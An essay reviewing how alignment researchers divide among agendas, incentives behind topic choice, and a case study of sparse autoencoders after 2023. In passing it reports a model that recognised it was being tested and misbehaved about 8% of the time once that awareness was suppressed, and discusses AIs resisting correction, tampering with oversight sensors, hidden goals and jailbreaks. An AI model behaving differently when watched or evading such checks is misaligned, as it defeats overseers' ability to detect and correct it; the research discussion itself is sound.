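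The table leaves out the largest group, the people, mostly at AI companies, who train models further to adjust their behaviour. Arb Research puts their number at more than 500 "in some sense". Much of this training also makes a commercial product more pleasant to use, so how many of them count as alignment researchers is debatable.

Fourteen of the agendas are in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and their estimates add up to between 384 and 934 people. The eight theoretical agendas with an estimate add up to between 14 and 73. Arb Research counts some people under several agendas, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

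Arb Research admits that its list mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about. Its reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and were not specialists in most of them. The list could easily miss a researcher who has spent a year on a hard problem without publishing anything, so it may make the field look more concentrated than it is.

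*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people by organisation instead, and finds about 600 in technical AI safety. It lists 122 people at interpretability organisations and 8 at active organisations for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are. But it gives each organisation only one label, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic go under interpretability, although Arb Research lists twelve other safety teams there. The numbers are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader pointed out that the latest update had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current total might also be 50% to 100% too low.

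A newer count, from 2026, covers only papers, specifically the 55,794 that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability, 27 on agent foundations and 9 on control. Such a count can miss most of the work on an agenda, because much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts. Control has fewer papers than agent foundations in this count, but Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control from a single year, against 10 on agent foundations.

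### Few people does not mean neglect

We can't judge from headcounts alone whether an agenda has too many or too few researchers. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the value of work on an agenda grows with the square root of the amount of work. If 75 people work on sparse coding and 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda, the split is right if sparse coding is five times as important. Sparse coding has too many people if it is only twice as important, and too few if it is ten times as important. Alignment researchers disagree about the value of agendas by much more than this, and some think that whole agendas are worthless.

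An agenda's headcount also depends on how the compilers separate one agenda from another. Arb Research split and merged many agendas for the 2025 review, and says that an agenda may be united by similar methods, similar aims or particular leaders. Dividing sparse coding into five smaller agendas would make each look less crowded without changing anyone's work.

Counting people by problem instead of by method comes closer to measuring neglect. Arb Research guesses which long-standing problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. By its guesses, only six agendas address the worry that a capable AI would naturally resist correction. Five of them together have an estimated 13 to 45 people, and the sixth, agent foundations, has no estimate. This seems very few, because people could fix many other mistakes in an AI that accepted correction. The total leaves out people who test whether current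 models resist shutdown and people who train models to follow instructions. People disagree about whether these groups are working on the same problem.

Claims that a topic is neglected often come from people who have chosen to work on it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and hopes to use them to detect misalignment. Its incoming head writes in *Returning to ARC* that the safety community undervalues this type of work. Few people do work on it. But anyone who took the job would probably think highly of the work, so the claim is weak evidence that others undervalue it.

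At least one company, AE Studio, has about 15 people searching for neglected approaches to alignment, but they give priority to methods that also make models more capable. This makes them less likely to take up ideas that would make models safer but less useful, which are also the ideas other companies have the least reason to pursue.

### Papers, votes, mentors, jobs and grants

None of these counts includes citations, and nobody seems to have measured whether alignment researchers change topic to get more citations. For a long time, wanting an academic career was a reason to avoid alignment. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says most academics dismissed it as "very fringe" until quite recently. Conferences are evidently more open to safety work now, since its share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

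The mix of topics at these conferences also changed. Adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, was the largest area at first and already had an academic audience. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. Researchers may have moved to topics that reviewers liked, but language models had also given them much more to interpret. The count leaves out rejected papers, so it cannot show which topics reviewers preferred.

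Most safety papers at these conferences now come from outside the dedicated safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Researchers outside that community probably face the ordinary incentives of machine learning, where papers on growing topics have ranked higher in citations. Evidence from other fields is likely a better guide to how they choose topics than what people in the alignment community say about its rewards.

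Votes and comments on forums matter mainly within the forums' own community, and there is little evidence that they affect which topics researchers choose. Arb Research describes its 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based" than before, which suggests that its earlier lists grouped some research around admired individuals. A forum could run a version of Chupilkin's experiment with people by hiding the votes on randomly chosen posts and tracking which ideas readers took up.

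Fellowships produce much of the published work. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, was the main organisation behind 48 of the conference papers, more than any university or company. The counting method favours fellowships, because a fellowship can count as the main organisation if the paper merely acknowledges it, whereas a company has to lead the paper. Google DeepMind led 42 papers but had at least one author on 107. Still, mentors who bring a research agenda have many chances to pass it on to newcomers.

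This does not show that mentors change what newcomers work on, because applicants can choose mentors whose topics they already like. A fairer test would compare applicants an interpretability mentor narrowly accepted with those the same mentor narrowly rejected. If both groups were equally likely to be working on interpretability two years later, the mentor had little effect on their topic.

Laboratory jobs offer the clearest evidence, because an employer can change several people's topics at once. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025. But employers may have limited control. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". A laboratory can still influence topics through whom it hires.

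Laboratories might also pay more for alignment work that helps them build better models. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, an online discussion, considers whether people overinvest in interpretability for this reason. One participant compares interpretability's influence to that of a popular linear algebra textbook, which has surely helped machine learning although nobody can point to a specific result. If the comparison is right, interpretability may help laboratories, but both that benefit and any effect it has on researchers' choices would be very hard to measure.

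What a job offers also influences the type of work people choose. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that researchers get more status, pay and access to good offices and advisers than people who start organisations. This could indirectly affect which topics get studied, because if no existing organisation works on a problem, someone may have to start one before anyone can be hired to work on it.

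A few decision-makers could change the field most easily through grants. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed the areas the funder wanted to support and offered about $40 million over five months. Of the conference safety papers, 120 acknowledge the funder, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and only 10 acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder. Researchers who need money have a reason to propose something from such a list, but showing that the list changed their topics would require knowing what they had planned before they read it.

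Other funders may have different tastes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced the first 60 grants from its £27 million Alignment Project. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, is funding 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each under *Mathematics for Safe AI*. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in a year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million, though not necessarily all for alignment research. A researcher whose topic one funder dislikes therefore has somewhere else to apply, provided the funders do not all rely on the same advisers.

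### How a field can drift without anyone chasing rewards

A field can drift towards easy topics even if researchers choose what to work on without considering citations, jobs or grants. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) explains how with a story about two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has learned even when people cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue to help a human judge find the truth.

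After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Neither chose a topic for the rewards, and the funders may sincerely be trying to support good work. They can see that Bob has made progress, but they cannot easily see whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

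Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. Each year, 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy problems produce results, and everyone else leaves. After one year, 10 people remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After two years, the numbers are 2 and 32, so the share of researchers on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 6%. As in O'Connor's simulation of laboratories, the field changes even though no individual has become more cautious.

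Wentworth thinks selection is the largest part of the explanation, but adds that people also flinch from hard problems. In another story, Carol realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She sees no way to start on this problem, so she returns to an easier version. She may tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or not think about it because her friends treat her work as valuable.

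The heads of AI laboratories may also select which views spread. Wentworth imagines one who meets two safety thinkers. One thinker believes that alignment is incompatible with a race to build powerful AI, while the other's views leave some room for racing. The head adopts the second thinker's views as company policy. If the laboratory then hired people who shared those views, it would spread them through the field, even if every researcher it hired was sincere.

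Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, and the selection argument does not show otherwise. He assumes that most researchers are avoiding the problems that matter, and refers readers who disagree to other posts. Alice's departure may not be a loss, since by his account she was getting nowhere. The field loses something only if it also drives out people who would have made progress, or stops looking for them.

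Wentworth blames recruitment through the university clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He thinks most club members lack the technical skill to make progress on the hardest problems, so he would instead recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community. If he is right about skill, more patient funders would not be enough, because they would be paying people like Alice to stay stuck for longer.

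The 2025 counts do not fit the story of Alice and Bob neatly. Arb Research lists nine outputs on extracting latent knowledge, from an estimated 20 to 40 people, but only six on debate. ARIA's mathematical projects include one on Alice's problem. Wentworth could reply that most of these researchers have, like Carol, replaced the real problem with an easier one. That may be true, but if every result is taken as proof that the problem was easy, no list of published work could be evidence against the argument.

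A better test would follow several hundred newcomers from their first project. Independent judges would rate how hard each problem was before anyone knew the results, and the study would record who was still working on it three years later. If those on hard problems left more often, that would be evidence of selection. Fellowship and small-grant records may already contain much of the necessary data.

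### Is tractable work a distraction?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, one critic drew a comparison with the history of AI. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of understanding, but neural networks turned out to be a large step forward. The critic estimated that at least 90% of NeurIPS papers contribute nothing to general AI, even though the field has advanced quickly. A field can therefore reward a lot of useless work and still make progress, as long as a few people do something valuable.

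Wentworth answered that the problem in alignment is that the bad work is the most popular, not that there is so much of it. The critic replied that this had been true of AI as well. The paper on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with size, went almost unnoticed when it came out, and many academics disliked GPT-2. This weakens the argument that a field will fail if its most popular work is bad. But researchers building more capable AI could see their models improve, whereas alignment researchers may not find out whether a method works on a far more capable system until it is too late to try another.

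The two agreed more about interpretability. Wentworth thought most of it was poor too, but that the field rewarded it fairly sensibly, and that it might plausibly solve the core problems if we had about ten times as long as we seem to have. His complaint therefore applies less to interpretability, which is the largest group of agendas in Arb Research's count. He was much harsher about several other agendas, including attempts to train small models that show a specific kind of misalignment, which he considered basically useless for aligning an AI much smarter than people.

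Another commenter shared many of Wentworth's worries but criticised how he and others expressed them. The commenter wrote that they often repeat that a project ignores the hard part of the problem, without working through its details to show where it would fail. In the commenter's experience, researchers are often willing to discuss where their projects might fail, and even change direction. If so, some of them may work on easy topics because nobody has given them a specific reason to switch, which would be easier to fix than the incentives of the whole field.

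Tractable work provides feedback, which is the most practical argument for it. A newcomer who tries ten small experiments in a year finds out ten times whether an idea was right and may learn to choose better ones, while someone who spends the year on a single very hard problem may learn only that it is hard. So even someone who intends to solve a hard problem could benefit from starting with easy ones.

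This works only if the easier problem resembles the hard one in the ways that matter. In Carol's case it doesn't, because an AI that tampers with its sensors removes the feedback itself. Experiments on sensors that work properly would give her clear answers, but they wouldn't show her what to do about sensors the AI has tampered with. Debate researchers could argue that they are in a better position, since they can already have a model argue for false claims and see whether human judges notice. It is uncertain how much their results will apply to a more capable debater, but they can at least study a version of the hard problem now.

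### Does the field reward ambition?

In 2026, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote a short post wishing that the typical AI safety researcher would take on more ambitious problems. Braun argued that jobs and funding were biased against such work, and thanked people who had taken the risk even when their projects had not worked out. As an example of the financial cost, Braun guessed that Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts in order to apply the lessons to AI, could earn at least ten times as much doing something less ambitious at a lab.

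The first person to reply agreed about jobs, because AI companies tend to push people towards whatever the company currently needs, but not about funding. Byrnes has a funder, the Astera Institute. Braun accepted that ambitious researchers can get grants, but argued that proposals without short-term milestones are very hard to evaluate, especially when the applicant has little visible experience. Braun thought this was probably true of every field and did not claim that grantmakers could easily fix it.

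A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then estimated that, over the previous year, the organisation had made around $40 million in grants for technical work that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. The grantmaker counted only projects by people who were trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI and who knew the alignment literature well. The estimate was a quick one, and some of the money had not yet been paid out.

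The $40 million in grants would pay for 160 researchers for one year if each costs $250,000 a year. By Arb Research's highest estimates, 73 people work on the theoretical agendas and another 100 on guaranteed-safe AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system produces. The grants could pay for nearly all of them for a year, or about half of them for two years. It is therefore hard to argue that mathematical work is short of money in general, though it may have been when some of its potential researchers were choosing a topic.

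The grantmaker described the figure as a rough limit on how strongly funders could be discouraging ambition, and did not claim that it settled the question or that the amount was enough. Even a rough limit has to be compared with spending on all other alignment research, since $40 million would look generous beside $60 million but much less so beside $400 million. It also matters how many good proposals the funder turned down, and whether researchers with ambitious ideas applied at all.

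Others in the discussion thought money was not the main obstacle. One suggested that only a few dozen people could properly judge the most unusual proposals, and that these people tend to have strong views and favourite projects of their own. Braun had heard that leading interpretability researchers could assess far more proposals than they are asked to. These claims can both be true if funders consult too few experts, in which case paying more people to review proposals could help more than enlarging the budget.

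Several people also doubted that more ambition would improve the research. One commenter thought that someone new to research, as the typical safety researcher may be, should not aim much higher. Another argued that ambition can make people ignore interesting results that they do not yet know how to build on. Braun agreed that narrow projects are valuable, particularly for newcomers, but wanted researchers to be aware that they were choosing them and why.

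The sharpest disagreement was about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network produces its behaviour. The first person to reply thought it had probably been quite bad for AI safety overall, because its researchers could have done other work instead. On this view, its ambition was part of the problem, and people should have turned to practical uses earlier or been more careful in their claims. Braun counted some mechanistic interpretability as ambitious work that had been worth doing, but considered it incremental to apply sparse autoencoders to a new problem or make small improvements to them.

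The two may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both could accept that a few people should have tried to understand networks completely, and that too many others followed with minor variations. Whether this harmed the field depends on what the followers would have done instead. The field lost something if they would have worked on control and control was more valuable, but not if interpretability drew them into alignment from another field.

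## Dictionary learning after 2023: was it herding?

Dictionary learning is a good test case for crowding in alignment research because interest in it grew quickly after two papers in autumn 2023, and one of the teams that worked on it most later suspected that the field had invested too much in it. If that team was right, it matters why so many people chose the topic and whether they could have known better at the time.

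### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, the model's activations. Dictionary learning breaks such a list into a combination of many learned directions, with only a few in use at once, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. The decoder has a direction for each entry of z. It multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both parts to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

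‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many or large entries. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the SAE has learned three directions: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for law and (0.6, 0.8) for cooking. The activation (3, 4) could be 3 units of French plus 4 of law, or 5 units of cooking. Both descriptions reproduce it exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours cooking. The penalty also distorts the amounts. If λ is 0.1, using 4.95 units of cooking instead of 5 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. If λ is 10 or more, the loss is lowest when all the amounts are zero. Many newer designs therefore limit the number of non-zero entries directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

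The loss has no term for concepts. Even if the text were a French contract, the SAE in the example would still indicate cooking. A low loss is therefore only indirect evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

### Why the 2023 results drew people in

In 2023, it looked hopeless to read a network in the obvious way, by looking at its neurons, the individual units inside its layers. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata recalls two measurements from that year. When Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network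 with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping directions, as in the example of French, law and cooking. An SAE might be able to separate these directions.

Dictionary learning predates 2023. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) mentions work on images from 2011, and others had applied the method to language models by 2021. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Anthropic followed with its own study in October. The directions they found, which researchers call features, often made sense to a human reader. Some responded to DNA sequences or legal language, and one in Anthropic's 512-neuron model seemed to represent God.

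Cunningham and colleagues also needed no labelled examples, and far less computing power than it takes to train a language model. They had an ambitious hope for the method, which they called "enumerative safety". If researchers could list every feature in a model and explain what the model does with them, they might be able to guarantee that it would never deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* also made the link to safety, pointing out that it is hard to certify a model as safe without knowing why it behaves as it does.

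### How much the topic grew

There seems to be no reliable count of SAE papers, citations or researchers by year. Arb Research's 2025 estimate is 50 to 100 full-time researchers on sparse coding, but there is no earlier figure to compare it to. Other descriptions cover interpretability as a whole. The podcaster Robert Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions tens of millions of dollars entering the field.

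*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has the best dated record, a list of eight SAE designs. The first dates from October 2023, the second appeared in late April 2024, five more followed by the end of July, and the last came out in December. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of ready-made SAEs for its Gemma models, and the start-up Goodfire released an interface for adjusting Llama 3 through its features. These dates and releases show a burst of activity in 2024, but not how many people it involved.

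### SAEs against simple classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with probing, which is training a classifier on a model's activations to detect a given property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with a few SAE features. If those features correspond to concepts, an SAE probe should need less data and make fewer obvious mistakes.

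They gathered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and compared SAE probes with five standard methods. They also made the tasks harder by providing very few examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabelling some of the data. To imitate a practitioner, they picked whichever method did best on a validation set and then measured its accuracy on fresh examples. Under ordinary conditions, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks, and average accuracy was slightly lower than without SAEs. In the harder conditions, SAEs made no meaningful difference on average.

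SAE probes also did worse on unfamiliar data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English but only 0.64 in French. A reader of its label would have expected it to recognise the idea in any language.

Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it, but much of the advantage came from comparing SAE probes with a weak baseline. SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks when they used the whole text and the standard probe used only the last word or so, but on 8.7% when both used the whole text.

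Before this study, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs did not help with a practical task. Either few people had run such tests, or those who had did not publish the results. Either way, someone choosing a topic in 2024 would have seen many improvements to SAEs and hardly any evidence on whether they were useful.

### Google DeepMind cuts back

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a safety problem, training probes to detect whether a user wanted something harmful from a model. For the difficult part of the test, they used prompts from new sources and new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). They also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

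Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on new ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. This probe did worse too, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the task needed.

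The team stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs partly because of this test. It also cited poor results on other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and the scarcity of convincing successes. It speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, but expected them to remain useful and still saw value in fixing their flaws. The two probing studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both.

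Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing was a poor test, because even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe that used only a few of them might not work any better on unfamiliar data. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a linear probe learns the human definition of harm directly from the labels, whereas an SAE may find a slightly different concept that the model actually uses, and suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request. These are good reasons not to treat the result as proof that SAEs fail to find a model's concepts. They are a weaker defence of SAEs as a practical monitoring tool, because somebody who wants to catch harmful requests can just use the linear probe.

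By late 2025 the team had changed its approach more broadly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a concrete task related to safety and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model could tell it was being tested. Researchers made the model less aware of the test by subtracting the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to make such a task easier.

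### SAEs against known answers

There is no list of the true features in a real language model, so nobody can check how many of them an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained four SAE designs on them. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active up to 20,000 times as often as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

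An SAE can explain so much with so few directions because it finds the common ones. Under the formula that generated the data, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. Missing the rare directions hardly affects a rough description of what a model is doing, but it is a serious problem for enumerative safety, because the feature for deceiving a user might be one of them.

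The results also depended heavily on the SAE's design. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design found three out of 3,200. The experiment assumes that activations are made up of overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis claims. That assumption has since come into question.

In another experiment, on a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they kept part of the network random or nearly random.

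| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They conclude that good scores on these measures cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. However, one version of the restricted SAEs, which matched ordinary SAEs on the fit of its descriptions, still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction could move away from its random start as long as the two kept a similarity of at least 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The scores are poor evidence that SAEs work, but the comparison doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

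### Back to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that individual neurons were more useful than the field had thought. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do. Cammarata went much further in his essay. He estimated that, if we treat positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions.

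Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, also thinks that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and he had helped find a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks nothing was hidden there, and says he never saw another example like it.

In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron adds the name John in response to both a question about the Gospels and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, two inputs that otherwise look unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Goodfire's own follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and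 colleagues, 2026), found that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they fire.

Some researchers are unconvinced. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Even if a model's parts are readable, we may not understand how they work together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or part of a word to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, although this was a smaller share of its neurons.

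Neurons don't obviously beat simple probes either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

If the case for neurons holds up, one of the main reasons for using SAEs was mistaken. But people who gave up on neurons in 2023 had evidence from much more than a single circuit. Several groups had found neurons that responded to unrelated things, and automated descriptions of neurons often fitted badly. Cammarata's results depend on better tools and newer models, so a researcher who had stuck with neurons in 2023 might have made no progress for two years.

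### Was it a reasonable bet?

SAEs have done best at finding things nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind credits them with helping to reveal that language models represent whether they know about a person or place and sometimes plan ahead. SAEs also helped researchers extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described SAEs as pretty great for generating unexpected hypotheses, but worse than simple methods when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

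SAEs can also expose faults in data. Smith and colleagues used them to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant details of formatting, which a probe could have learned to detect instead of harm. The linear probes might have looked worse without that discovery, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature that many labels were wrong in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. However, simpler methods could probably have found both problems. Marks made a similar concession about the hidden goal, since searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

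SAEs have also improved. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by a design called Matryoshka, which reduced the tendency of specific features to activate in place of a general one. But Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in probing across the eight designs they listed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) introduced a new version of SAEs and still called them "a valuable tool". A month earlier, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had presented an alternative that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It also compresses and reconstructs activations, so some of what people learned from SAEs may have carried over.

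The best argument for the original bet is that a complete list of a model's features would have been extremely valuable, and nobody could tell whether SAEs would provide one without trying. That justifies some investment, but not an unlimited amount. In Kitcher's formula from earlier, n people give a method a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success. If k is 0.05, 20 people give the method 63% of its maximum chance, p, while 60 give it 95% and 100 give it 99%, so the last 40 people add very little. Nobody knows the real value of k, but the first people to work on SAEs could have been right to do so even if later ones made the topic crowded.

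### What newcomers could have known

Shared evidence explains the start of the boom fairly well. The method had existed for years without attracting many researchers, and interest grew after the 2023 papers showed readable features. Two groups published similar results within about a month, which suggests that the idea was promising enough for people to pursue without following others. However, both groups built on earlier work on superposition.

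It is less clear that the evidence justified the number of people who joined in 2024. The DeepMind team says that in the six months after Anthropic's paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could give a readable account of an arbitrary activation. It established that the method still worked on large models and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it didn't know how much a given reduction in error mattered.

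A newcomer could see Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all working on SAEs, but couldn't tell from outside whether they had chosen independently. Suppose that a laboratory's choice is right 70% of the time, and that before seeing any of these choices the newcomer would think SAEs equally likely to be a good or a bad bet. Three independent choices would raise the chance of a good bet to 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. But if two of the laboratories joined because they trusted Anthropic's result, the newcomer has only one piece of evidence and should put the chance at 70%.

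Some warnings were available. A commenter on the DeepMind results described a 2023 project which found that linear probes were excellent classifiers, and that subtracting the averages of two groups of activations worked well for changing a model's behaviour. These findings took up only one figure in a longer paper, and the commenter regretted not giving them more prominence. Google DeepMind thanks several people, including Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, for arguing earlier that interpretability should prove itself on practical tasks. By January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had catalogued the flaws of SAEs. Its lead author, Lee Sharkey, had helped write the Cunningham paper. Arb Research's entry on *Reverse engineering* also links to several general critiques of interpretability. These warnings don't prove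 that newcomers were careless, because the results that looked discouraging in 2025 mostly did not exist when they joined.

### Did the leading laboratories set the direction?

The AI labs clearly influenced research on dictionary learning after 2023. Of the eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues list, two came from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and Nanda co-wrote the papers on two of the other three. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the paper containing the list, so the list may favour work they knew well.

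An early-2024 progress update from Google DeepMind shows how this influence worked. The team took many of its questions from Anthropic but checked the answers itself. Its two main goals were to scale up SAEs and to study how they behave. It borrowed the update's format from Anthropic's monthly reports, and several of its experiments tested Anthropic's suggestions. One suggestion was a way to revive features that never become active. The team found that this worked less well than the existing method, improved it until it worked about as well, and saw no good reason to switch. From another set of suggestions, the team adopted only one setting.

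This kind of imitation is fairly healthy, but it can still cause crowding. A team that carefully tests ten ways to improve SAEs may never ask whether it should be working on SAEs. Students may also follow their mentors. Kantamneni and Engels did their study in Nanda's group at the MATS fellowship, and in this case their mentor's influence led them to test SAEs critically.

### Tools, easy results and taste

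Free tools probably kept the topic popular, but they can't explain how it began. Gemma Scope uses a design first published in July 2024, when most of the designs on the list had appeared or were about to. Once it was released, researchers could skip the expensive step of training their own SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions of many features, made SAEs even easier to use. Kantamneni and colleagues admit that ordinary probes could have revealed much of what SAEs did about their data, but a ready-made system for describing SAE features already existed. The same tools also made it much easier to show what was wrong with SAEs.

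No data exist on whether SAE papers brought researchers more citations or better jobs than other alignment work. But progress on SAEs was easy to measure, which appeals to a researcher who needs a paper. A researcher could change the design, show lower reconstruction error with the same number of active features, and have a clear result. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that such measures are easy to optimise but may not reflect real understanding. Because progress was easy to measure, improving an SAE was a conservative choice by 2024, even though the topic was new. Competition did little to drive people away, since each researcher could publish a separate improvement.

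Google DeepMind suggests shared taste as another cause. It describes a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own, towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. A complete account of a neural network is a more attractive goal than a slightly better classifier. If most people in the field share that preference, they could all choose to work on SAEs without copying each other or expecting any reward.

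### How quickly people left

The boom doesn't seem to have ended when one prominent team left, as it might have if most people had joined only because others had. Google DeepMind cut back about a year and a half after Anthropic's paper, yet Arb Research listed 44 outputs on sparse coding in the year to November 2025. Goodfire retired its SAE interface in February 2026, according to a note on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Anthropic kept developing SAEs that year, although by December its interpretability team had moved away from trying to break models down completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey attributes this change mainly to a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and monitor reasoning that models do not write down.

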